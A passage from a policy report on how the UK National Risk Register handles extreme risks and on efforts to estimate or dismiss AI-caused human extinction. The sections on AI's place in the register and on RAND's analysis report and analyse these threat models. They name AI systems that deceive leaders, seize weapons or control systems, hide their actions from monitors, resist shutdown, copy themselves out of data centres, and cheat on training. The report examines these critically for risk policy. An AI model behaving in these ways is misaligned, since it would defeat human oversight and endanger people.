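These bands work well enough for comparing a heatwave with a rail accident, but they are much less useful at the extremes, where the hardest decisions about dismissal arise. Risks of 1 in 600 and 1 in a billion both score 1 for likelihood, and an event that kills 1,100 people gets the same impact score of 5 as one that kills the whole population. In the earlier worked example, the boundary between dismissing and monitoring was 1 in 5,000, which is inside the lowest likelihood band, so an official could not tell from the score alone which side of the boundary a scenario was on.

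The two assessment periods also make attacks look rarer than they are. Suppose a cyber attack has a 4% chance of happening in two years and a dam collapse has a 4% chance in five. Both score 3, but if the cyber attack stayed equally likely from year to year, its chance over five years would be almost 10%, which would score 4.

Scores can change a great deal when somebody reassesses a risk. The 2023 and 2025 editions gave a failure of the water supply an impact score of 1. The 2026 edition gives it a 5, because further analysis found much more serious effects on essential services than officials had expected. On the economic scale, that is the difference between millions of pounds and tens of billions. The correction supports regular review, but for almost three years anyone who set priorities by these scores would have ranked water failure near the bottom.

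### What the 2026 edition added

The Cabinet Office announced in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) that the government had added seven risks to the register in July 2026. They include interference in elections and other democratic processes, and cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water systems and police systems. Another new risk, "digital resilience failure", draws on the IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

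The government also removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies to Europe from the register, explaining that Britain now relies less on Russian gas. This dismissal is better than most because the reason is public and anyone can check whether it still holds. If Britain began buying Russian gas again, the case for restoring the risk would be obvious.

Most scenarios missing from the register were never entries, so nobody announced their removal. The government can leave a scenario out at two main points.

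### Leaving out the extremes

The first is the choice of the worst-case scenario. The owner discounts "highly unlikely variations" of the risk before anyone scores it. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses much the same rule, discounting "extreme or implausible variations".

The published method doesn't give a number for "highly unlikely". It includes a scale of standard phrases used by intelligence analysts, on which "highly unlikely" means a chance of 5% to 25%, but that can't be the meaning here because the register has entries with a likelihood below 0.2%. Each owner must therefore judge which scenarios are plausible, and two departments could set quite different thresholds without a reader being able to tell.

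As an invented example, suppose a pandemic has a 10% chance of happening in five years. In 19 cases out of 20 it would kill 200,000 people, and in the other case 5 million. The milder version accounts for 19,000 expected deaths (0.095 × 200,000) and the severe one for 25,000 (0.005 × 5 million). A risk owner who discounts the severe version as a highly unlikely variation leaves out more than half of the expected deaths. But if someone had listed the severe version as a separate risk, its 0.5% likelihood would have scored 2, and the register would have included it.

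An official can overlook the worst part of a danger by leaving it inside a broader entry, which is the reverse of the problem of splitting one danger into many.

The government has a reasonable defence for leaving scenarios out. It picks a representative set of risks, works out which consequences they share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, and builds capabilities that help with those consequences whatever the cause. A field hospital, for example, is useful even after an earthquake that nobody predicted. The government also adds a second scenario to an entry when that scenario would need significantly different planning, which is why coastal, river and surface-water floods have separate scores.

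The defence works if an extreme version of a risk needs more of what planners already have, but is weaker if it needs something else. Extra hospital beds help with a worse disease, but they don't help anyone regain control of an AI system running on rented computers abroad.

A scenario may also be left out for lack of evidence. Internal guidance for the classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, calls for scenarios that are "challenging yet plausible". It also lists problems with proposed risks, apparently as grounds for leaving them out, and one is too little evidence to assess the risk. The rule is understandable, because officials can't score a risk they can't assess, but it treats a lack of evidence like a low probability, which is the mistake that NIST warns against. It will affect risks from new technologies most, because these technologies have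 the shortest records.

### Slow dangers and sudden ones

The government also leaves out scenarios when it separates acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuous problem that wears down the economy, security or way of life over years, such as climate change or antibiotic resistance.

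Until 2020 the register included both acute and chronic risks. The government removed the chronic ones when it reviewed its method. Its *National Risk Register* (2023) explains that this was meant to make the register more useful to emergency planners, and argues that likelihood and impact scores do not suit risks with no clear beginning. For example, it makes no sense to estimate the probability that climate change will happen at least once in the next five years.

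A chronic risk has no worst-case scenario in the register, no score and no place on the chart that compares risks. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires police forces, councils and other local bodies to assess the risk of emergencies and keep plans for them, and they use the classified assessment to do so. It gives them a scenario to plan for when a risk is acute, but only background information when it is chronic.

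The division can hide a sudden event that lies beyond the assessment period. In *Climate Change*, a ministerial answer to a question in Parliament, Jarvis (2025) explained how the government had considered climate tipping points, at which part of the climate system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly. The register covers events likely to need an emergency response within two to five years, and officials consider how longer-term trends affect those events. A tipping point that might come in 2045 could therefore raise the score for flooding, but it would not have its own entry.

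### AI's place in the system

The 2023 register listed AI among its examples of chronic risks. The entry was less than a page long and mostly described policies, including a promise to set up a central team to identify and monitor AI risks. In the January 2025 edition, AI was one line in a table of chronic risks, and the accompanying text mentioned misinformation and lost economic competitiveness. Neither edition required anyone outside central government to do anything about AI.

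In July 2025 the UK government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, its first separate assessment of long-term dangers. Its four pages on AI cover biased decisions, job losses, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons, but do not mention loss of control. The analysis advises organisations on how to prepare, but its examples of safeguards "may not represent current government policy". Ministers plan to publish a new version before the end of the current Parliament, so this account of AI could be several years old by then.

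In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the science department had its own AI risk register, which covered the full range of AI risks to the country and included loss-of-control scenarios. So the government had not dismissed these scenarios, but Jarvis did not say whether the next national register would include them, how likely they were, who had to plan for them, or what sign would lead the government to add them.

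The July 2026 edition left AI among the chronic risks. It kept one real obligation for the departments that own acute risks, which must give evidence at every update of how chronic risks, including AI, make their own risks worse. For example, the department that owns "cyber attack" has to consider that AI lets less skilled criminals launch attacks and skilled ones work faster.

This is a sensible way to handle AI as a tool, because somebody already owns the risk that the tool makes worse. It fails when the AI system itself is the source of the danger. If an AI agent copied itself out of a data centre with no criminal behind it, the risk would have no obvious owner. Climate change is also a chronic risk, and officials leave it out of the register, but they include entries for heatwaves, floods and droughts. Loss of control of AI has no entry, although it could happen as suddenly as a flood.

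Several incidents in the summer of 2026 soon made the gap more obvious. In September the AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that AI agents in these incidents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had all reported cases.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the measures with which the government responded on 12 October. Officials had already used advanced AI in two pilot projects to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems, and they now planned to extend the work. The other measures were mostly commitments to consider or study further action. Ministers would "explore" strengthening a cyber security bill so that it protected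 hospitals and utilities against AI risks, including loss of control. They would also "look at" how companies could report near misses. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would study how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. None of the measures yet placed a legal duty on AI companies or hospitals.

The Cabinet Office also observed that a major incident with AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments know how to handle, and would require new expertise. This describes an acute risk and gives reason to doubt that general-purpose emergency plans would be enough.

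Officials who doubt that anyone can estimate the likelihood of such an incident could still score it, because the bands are wide and the government already scores terrorist attacks by judgement. They could start from existing estimates, such as the Delphi panel's, which were above 5% for every kind of AI risk. If they think these figures are far too high, they could publish a lower score with their reasons, so that people who disagree could challenge them.

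The length of the assessment period would be a harder problem. According to Narayan, the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it would increase almost 30-fold over two years and roughly 4,000-fold over five, the two periods used in the register. An estimate for AI would need a shorter period than either, or a date by which someone has to revise it.

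The classified assessment may already have an entry for loss of control, because the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version. Jarvis didn't suggest in the answer that loss of control is one of them.

### What happened with pandemics

The register's method has had one severe test, the Covid-19 pandemic. Before 2020, the government treated pandemic influenza as one of the gravest risks to the country. In the 2017 edition, it expected a flu pandemic to make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. For new infectious diseases, which had a separate entry, it expected several thousand people to fall ill and up to 100 to die.

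Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. That is within the register's range for deaths from influenza, but at least 2,000 times its figure for a new disease. The register included a large pandemic of a familiar disease and a small outbreak of a new one, but not a large pandemic of a new disease.

The government later explained that it had expected a plan for influenza to work for most other diseases that spread through the air. This was partly right, because hospitals would fill up and staff would fall ill in either case. But influenza spreads so quickly that the planners had assumed they could not stop it, so they prepared to treat the sick and bury the dead. They had not prepared to test millions of people, trace their contacts or close the schools. South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015, and was able to test and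 trace on a large scale within weeks when Covid arrived.

Two official inquiries examined the method. A House of Lords committee reported first, in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It objected to how much the assessment depended on likelihood. Estimates of likelihood are least reliable for rare events, and a low score can push a devastating risk down the list. The committee also thought the two-year period then used for all risks was too short.

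The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In its view, the government had relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and on its likelihood. Planners had also concentrated on coping with a disease instead of preventing its spread, and had paid too little attention to how one risk sets off another. The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range, and consider long-term and short-term risks together.

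The likelihood score was reasonable. The 2026 edition puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years at 5% to 25%. If only the pandemics that began in 1918 and 2020 count as catastrophic, there have been two in 108 years, or about a 9% chance in any five-year period. The damage came from also using likelihood to choose the one pandemic scenario that everybody would plan for. Influenza was the most likely cause, so an influenza pandemic became the only scenario on that scale.

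The government has changed a good deal since then:

- It lengthened the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, after a review that drew on the Lords inquiry.
- It replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic, and now plans for all five routes by which diseases spread.
- It updates risks when new evidence arrives instead of waiting for the next full assessment.
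- It added "disease X", a pandemic from a germ that nobody has identified yet, to its planning.

Disease X is the most interesting of these because planners can decide how many people might fall ill without knowing what the germ is. They could treat AI the same way. An entry for a serious incident with autonomous AI agents wouldn't have to specify which company's model was involved or why it misbehaved.

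Other parts of the method have stayed the same. Risk owners still exclude highly unlikely extremes before scoring. The Inquiry wanted the government to consider long-term and short-term risks together, but in its June 2025 update on that recommendation, the government still described the national assessment as covering acute risks. It published the Chronic Risks Analysis separately a month later.

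### Horizon scanning

A register can only rank risks that somebody has proposed. Horizon scanning is the organised search for risks not yet on any list. Scanners look for weak signals, early and ambiguous signs of change such as one odd laboratory result. They also imagine wild cards, events that seem very unlikely but would have enormous effects. Many then have experts score the items in structured rounds, as in the Delphi method, to decide which deserve more work.

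The British government's programme belongs to the Government Office for Science, which helped to write the Chronic Risks Analysis. The analysis includes instructions for organisations that want to try the office's methods:

1. Choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, so that the group depends less on what it already thinks is important.
2. Write short scenarios in which the risks combine. In one example, AI makes ransomware worse while firms can't hire enough security staff to deal with it.
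3. Keep the most challenging scenario, and follow its consequences from one year ahead to 20 years or more.
4. List possible responses and pick the best three.

The instructions recommend a session at which "nothing is rejected as too improbable". If eleven people in a group of twelve think a scenario is impossible, the group still considers it. The group may even choose it, because the aim is to pick the scenario they will learn most from, not the most likely one. The register does the opposite and removes extreme scenarios first.

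The drawback is that nobody ever has to estimate a probability. The group produces three good ideas but no record of how likely it thought the scenario was, so it can't check later whether its judgement was good.

Conservation scientists have checked one of their own horizon scans. In 2009 the Cambridge biologist William Sutherland and other specialists looked for little-known issues that might have large effects on wildlife. They collected suggestions from colleagues, scored them, discussed a shortlist, scored it again and published the top 15 as *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*. One was microplastic pollution, which few people outside the field had heard of.

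Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the list a decade later in *Ten Years On* (2019). Five of the 15 issues had become widely important, including microplastics and laboratory-grown meat. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. This is a good record for a method that takes little more than a few days of each expert's time, though several of the reviewers were assessing their own work.

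The review measured only false alarms, which were the three issues that never emerged. To count false dismissals, the reviewers would also have had to check how many of the suggestions that did not make the top 15 turned out to matter.

This kind of scan will probably drop a suggestion that most participants think is impossible. Suppose 20 people score two issues from 0 to 10. Eighteen people give the first issue a 1 and two give it a 10, so its average is 1.9. Everybody gives the second issue a 4. The scan keeps the second issue, which nobody is very worried about, and drops the first, which two people are convinced is serious.

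The 18 will usually be right, but a panel of physicists in the autumn of 1933 might have scored nuclear power the same way, with Leo Szilard as one of the two dissenters. The average doesn't show the disagreement, which is the most useful part of the result. An organiser who also looked at the spread of scores could ask the two dissenters how the danger would come about and what experiment would show that they were wrong. This would take an afternoon, and the organiser could still drop the item if the dissenters had no answer.

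## Human extinction through AI: attempts to estimate it and to rule it out

Experts disagree about human extinction more than about any other AI scenario. Some call it impossible, and others expect it unless governments intervene. As with the particle colliders, nobody could learn from the first case, but here the laws of physics can't settle the question. In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, looked for any scenario in which AI could kill everyone and expected to find none.

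### RAND's search for a scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical of the danger because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered to be wiped out. One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try.

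Nine countries together own a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. The RAND team thinks some people would survive even if an AI fired every warhead, because the explosions could not reach everyone, there would be less ash than from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all the world's farmland. The team also considered three ways an AI might start such a war: a government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive leaders with false messages or sensor data, or it could break into the control systems. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that there was "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

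Extinction through an engineered disease was harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. The team thought deliberate design could push the death rate higher. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died. The team could neither rule out this scenario nor say whether it was likely.

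The third route was geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate. The team thought people could survive faster warming from carbon dioxide by moving, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and enough of them would leave people nowhere to live. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis. An AI would still have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitors, and the team found it unclear how AI would help with this.

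The sceptics therefore failed to prove their case but remained largely sceptical. They concluded that none of these extinction scenarios could happen by accident, and that even an actor who wanted to cause extinction would face severe obstacles. They also accepted that an attacker who combined several methods would face smaller obstacles, and that a population reduced to a few people might not survive the next natural disaster.

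RAND's design could refute the hypothesis but not confirm it, because a fourth route might have worked even if all three had failed. Rutherford was wrong about nuclear power because he treated the methods he knew as the only ones. The phrase "cannot rule out" also gives little information about probability, since it fits a chance of 1 in 10 as well as 1 in a billion. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, uses almost the same words. Vermeer gives no figure and doubts that such figures help policymakers.

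The RAND report's strict definition of extinction also limits which risks it can be used to dismiss. A nuclear war that killed half the world's people, about four billion, would not count as extinction. The report's finding on nuclear war is therefore not a reason for governments to stop worrying about AI in launch decisions.

### What an AI would need, and what to watch for

The team identified four capabilities and concluded that an AI would need all of them to succeed by any of the three routes. The list is useful for monitoring scenarios because each capability could leave evidence before a disaster. The second column below gives examples.

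| Capability | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Models that pursue destructive aims in tests when nobody has told them to |
| Control of key physical systems | AI with authority over weapons, laboratories or chemical plants |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | Models that conceal their actions or recruit human helpers |
| The ability to survive without human maintainers | Robots that keep power stations and data centres running unaided |

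Of these capabilities, the ability to keep running without human maintenance is the easiest to monitor. Machines that can repair a power station and make their own spare parts would be large, expensive and hard to hide, and industry would probably take years to build enough of them. Concealment is the hardest to monitor because a model that was very good at it would leave no evidence, so a test that finds no concealment becomes less reassuring as models improve.

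Vermeer noted in 2025 that developers had already seen AI capable of scheming and deception. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This list overlaps heavily with RAND's. Axios added that some AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously, as in the July 2026 break-out covered below. Because the report's judgement applies only to current systems, it has to be checked again when a company releases a new one.

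The most serious objection to RAND's analysis, made in Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, is that it leaves out scenarios in which humans lose control to AI before the killing starts. AI systems that already controlled governments, armies and factories would have unlimited time to hunt for survivors, the paper argues. They could turn one part of the population against another, as the organisers of past genocides did with simple weapons. They could also keep human workers alive to run the power stations until robots could take over, which would solve the maintenance problem RAND raised.

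The objection is sound if AI systems already have that much control, but it assumes they can gain it, which is the hardest step to establish. RAND's obstacles apply to an AI that attacks a world still run by people. The two sides could agree about what would happen in that world and in one controlled by AI systems, and still disagree about whether AI systems would ever gain that control.

A related dispute is whether an AI would need to have extinction as its objective to cause it. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions the well-known thought experiment in which AI turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. People die as a side effect, because the AI uses up what they need to live. RAND's requirement of a deliberate objective is convincing for a secret chemical programme, which nobody could run for years by mistake, but less convincing for an AI that already manages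 most of the world's industry.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, tried to quantify the disagreement. From June to October 2022 it brought together 169 people, who were either specialists in a particular danger or the superforecasters whose figures appeared earlier. They forecast alone, then argued in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. The institute's summary, written with Rose Hadshar, gives the median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from AI. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

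| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The figures of 0.03% and 1.1% used in earlier sections are forecasts for 2050. The gap between superforecasters and AI specialists is almost 40-fold in those forecasts and eightfold in the forecasts for 2100. Only about 30 AI specialists answered, compared with 88 superforecasters.

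Although the two groups could read each other's arguments for four months, hardly anyone changed their mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, because nobody would be embarrassed if their forecasts for 2100 turned out to be wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

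Different expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers surveyed participants again, asking them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. Most of the remaining disagreement must therefore be about what AGI would do. Sceptics in the tournament stressed how hard it would be to kill people in remote places, and that people would defend themselves. More worried participants replied that an AI would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and would need to succeed only once.

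The groups disagreed much less about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The eightfold difference in their probability estimates did not change this, because both groups apparently thought AI safety was underfunded. They differed when asked to divide $50bn from scratch. In the later survey, superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share and AI the second largest.

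### What later evidence says about the forecasters

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Across four tests of AI ability, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

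The four tests do not show that the specialists are also right about extinction. The tests measure related abilities, so a single mistake about the pace of progress could explain all four misses. Both groups were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Over all 38 questions, their accuracy was almost the same, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Most importantly, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about extinction.

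If the surprises have convinced a superforecaster that AGI will almost certainly arrive by 2070, the group's own answers imply that their extinction estimate should have risen from about 0.2% towards 1%. The evidence doesn't show whether 1% was a good estimate for a world with AGI.

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that its method suits extinction poorly, because feedback comes slowly and nobody knows which short-term events can stand in for the long-term outcome. The choice of participants is another problem. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also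 dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange scenarios seriously.

The wording of the question may matter more than any of this. The institute also asked college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

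Neither answer is obviously what people truly believe. A box marked "%" suggests a number between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning suggests a number with many zeros. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which set out the institute's plans after the tournament, describes a similar instability, in which people usually treat very small chances as zero but give one too much weight once asked to think about it. One of the institute's employees thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the specialists had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect would be a factor of 6,000, far more than the difference between the two groups.

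### A survey in which nothing is unlikely

The Delphi study mentioned earlier is newer and larger. Saeri and colleagues recruited its 272 experts from 37 countries, and about four in five finished all three rounds. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each of 24 kinds of risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100bn in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations carried on as they were. With pragmatic safeguards, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. None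 fell below 5%.

These numbers cover harms far smaller than extinction. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, whereas the 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as killing more than 800 million people. A $100bn loss can occur without killing anyone, and some kinds of AI-related harm were apparently near that scale already. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10bn, but raised it after a pilot showed that existing damage had exceeded it. Part of the 5% floor may therefore reflect a real chance of large but survivable losses.

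The answer format could produce another part. In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people who divide probability among the options on a form tend towards an equal share for each. With five levels, an expert who had no idea would put 20% on catastrophe. Suppose a quarter of a panel did this and everyone else put catastrophe at 0.1%. The average would be

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.1% ≈ 5.1%

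Three-quarters of this imaginary panel would put the risk at one-fiftieth of the published figure. A worried minority can raise an average, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The 2022 tournament used medians, which a minority can't raise in this way.

The format can't explain everything, because the experts did distinguish between risks. Assuming safeguards, they put the chance of catastrophe at 12% for environmental harm and 7% for competition between AI developers, compared with 17% for competition without safeguards. The ranking may therefore be useful even if the percentages are too high. Another reason to suspect they are too high is that if the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 71%, even with safeguards. Saeri and colleagues warn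 against combining the figures like this, since the risks overlap and one catastrophe could be counted under several of them. But they did not ask the experts for a combined estimate, which would have been a good check.

By the earlier calculation, all 24 risks are far above the threshold for dismissal, so an organisation can't use the survey to decide which to drop. The researchers also didn't ask what safeguards cost or how well they work.

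A few changes would make a later round of the survey more useful for triage. The organisers could ask half the panel for percentages and half for odds. They could add a control question with a known answer, such as the chance that an asteroid kills a million people in the next five years. If experts answered 3%, readers would know that the form cannot record small probabilities. The organisers could also publish medians and the number of experts who answered zero. The existing survey's data are public, so anyone can already calculate these figures for it.

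### The case for rejecting the scenario

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has for years dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that it was "complete B.S." LeCun argues that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, which shaped humans as social animals, and not from intelligence. He also thinks language models don't properly understand the physical world and can't plan well. He expects engineers to make AI gradually safer as they improve it, just as they did with jet engines.

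The best answer to the first argument is that a capable planner may resist being switched off without any wish to dominate, because it can't finish its task, whatever that is, once it is off. Engineers made jet engines safe by studying failures that the rest of the world survived. The same approach works for AI if the early failures are small and people notice them.

LeCun's point about the limits of current models has held up least well. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* made a similar case in 2025, citing disappointing new models and frequent factual errors as signs that progress had slowed. Since then, AI agents have broken into real systems, and the British government has told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has kept doubling every few months. A dismissal based on slow progress should have come up for review by now.

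Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a stronger argument, which doesn't assume that AI will stop improving. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that an invention may arrive suddenly, but hospitals, banks and armies take decades to reorganise around it. A clever system has little power unless such institutions give it authority, and they can limit its access, audit it and use other systems to check it.

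The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people will be cautious about handing authority to AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition between the United States and China could lead both to neglect safety. A general who fears that a rival's AI reacts faster has a reason to remove the human check. Rendall and colleagues also take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. They acknowledge that this is disputed and name David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* as one of the best arguments against it. Narayanan and Kapoor's decades of adjustment look realistic if that feedback is weak, but if it is strong, institutions may not have time to adapt.

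Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, by deriving it from a well-tested theory, or by personal judgement. Astronomers can use the first two methods for asteroids, but AI forecasters have only personal judgement. Governments, they argued, shouldn't restrict what people do on the basis of a number that nobody can check. The 600,000-fold effect of changing a question's wording strongly supports this view.

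Unreliable estimates of extinction risk don't justify dismissing it, since they can be too low as easily as too high. A government that does nothing is still making a choice, and that choice is right only if the probability is low enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the estimates but favour what this report calls monitoring. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty through research and better reporting of AI failures, and to make society more resilient in ways that would be worthwhile whatever the extinction risk.

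### The case for expecting it

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia reported the remark and his reason, which was that training rewards models for high scores instead of for being helpful, and that they are learning to cheat. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said at the same event that AI far beyond human ability was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

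*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, says the current course of AI development has an "unacceptably high" likelihood of ending in human extinction. It calls for creating the means to halt dangerous AI work and preparing for international agreements.

Critics can reply that a takeover isn't the same as extinction, a distinction Christiano drew in 2023 when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. They can add that cheating on a test is far from seizing control of a country, and that people who spend their careers on a danger are more likely than others to have believed in it from the start. The tournament's results give no reason to trust either side's long-range estimates. But Christiano's warning has an advantage over most forecasts of extinction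 because it includes a date. If nothing like a takeover has begun by the end of 2029, that will count against the view behind the warning, though less strongly if governments have imposed strict safeguards by then.

The philosopher John Hawthorne and colleagues clarify what a confident dismissal requires. They start from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject one of these two premises, which can be done in four ways. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming that powerful, or people might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that leave humanity alone, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that threatened them.

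Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four protections would save humanity 90% of the time if the others had failed. The chance that all of them fail is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If each works only 70% of the time, the chance is 0.3⁴, or about 1 in 120, and at 50% it is 1 in 16. Someone who puts the chance of extinction below 1 in 10,000 therefore has to be very sure of at least one protection, or fairly sure of all four. Thinking that something will probably prevent extinction isn't enough to justify so low an estimate. LeCun, for example, is very sure that engineers can give AI safe goals.

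### When the disagreement changes the decision

If neither side can prove its case, monitoring is the obvious compromise, and Vermeer recommends something close to it. He opposes shutting AI down because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He supports AI safety research, better pandemic surveillance, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and fewer nuclear weapons, which would all be useful even if AI never threatened anyone.

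Only some decisions depend on whether 0.38% or 3% is nearer the truth. If each of the 8 billion people alive is valued at $1m, a tenth of the figure used earlier for a government, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. Safeguards that halved the risk of extinction this century would then be worth up to about $15 trillion at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and up to $120 trillion at the specialists' 3%. Counting future generations would raise both sums, and discounting harm that is decades away would lower them.

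Both groups should therefore support safeguards that cost less than $15 trillion, about an eighth of the world's annual output. That easily covers better security at AI companies, independent testing and all the AI safety research anyone has proposed. The groups have reason to disagree only about measures that cost between $15 trillion and $120 trillion, such as a long halt to AI development.

For those measures, better evidence would be extremely valuable. A government that thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right would value a halt at $68 trillion on average. If the halt costs $50 trillion, the government should go ahead, for an expected gain of about $18 trillion. If it could first find out which group was right, it would halt only if the specialists were, and would then gain $70 trillion. The chance of that is one half, so its expected gain would be $35 trillion, which makes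 the information worth about $17 trillion.

That figure is an upper limit, and the strongest objection to monitoring is that the information may not come in time. An AI planning a takeover would have good reason to look harmless until it was ready. If AI progress speeds up sharply, disaster might follow a clear warning within weeks, while an international halt could take years to negotiate. In the earlier formula, h could be close to zero, in which case monitoring would amount to doing nothing.

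Negotiating a halt is slow, so governments could raise h by agreeing now on its terms and on the evidence that would bring it into force, such as a model that hid sabotage from its developers in a test, or data centres that could run for months without human staff. This would cost far less than $15 trillion, so superforecasters and specialists could both support it.

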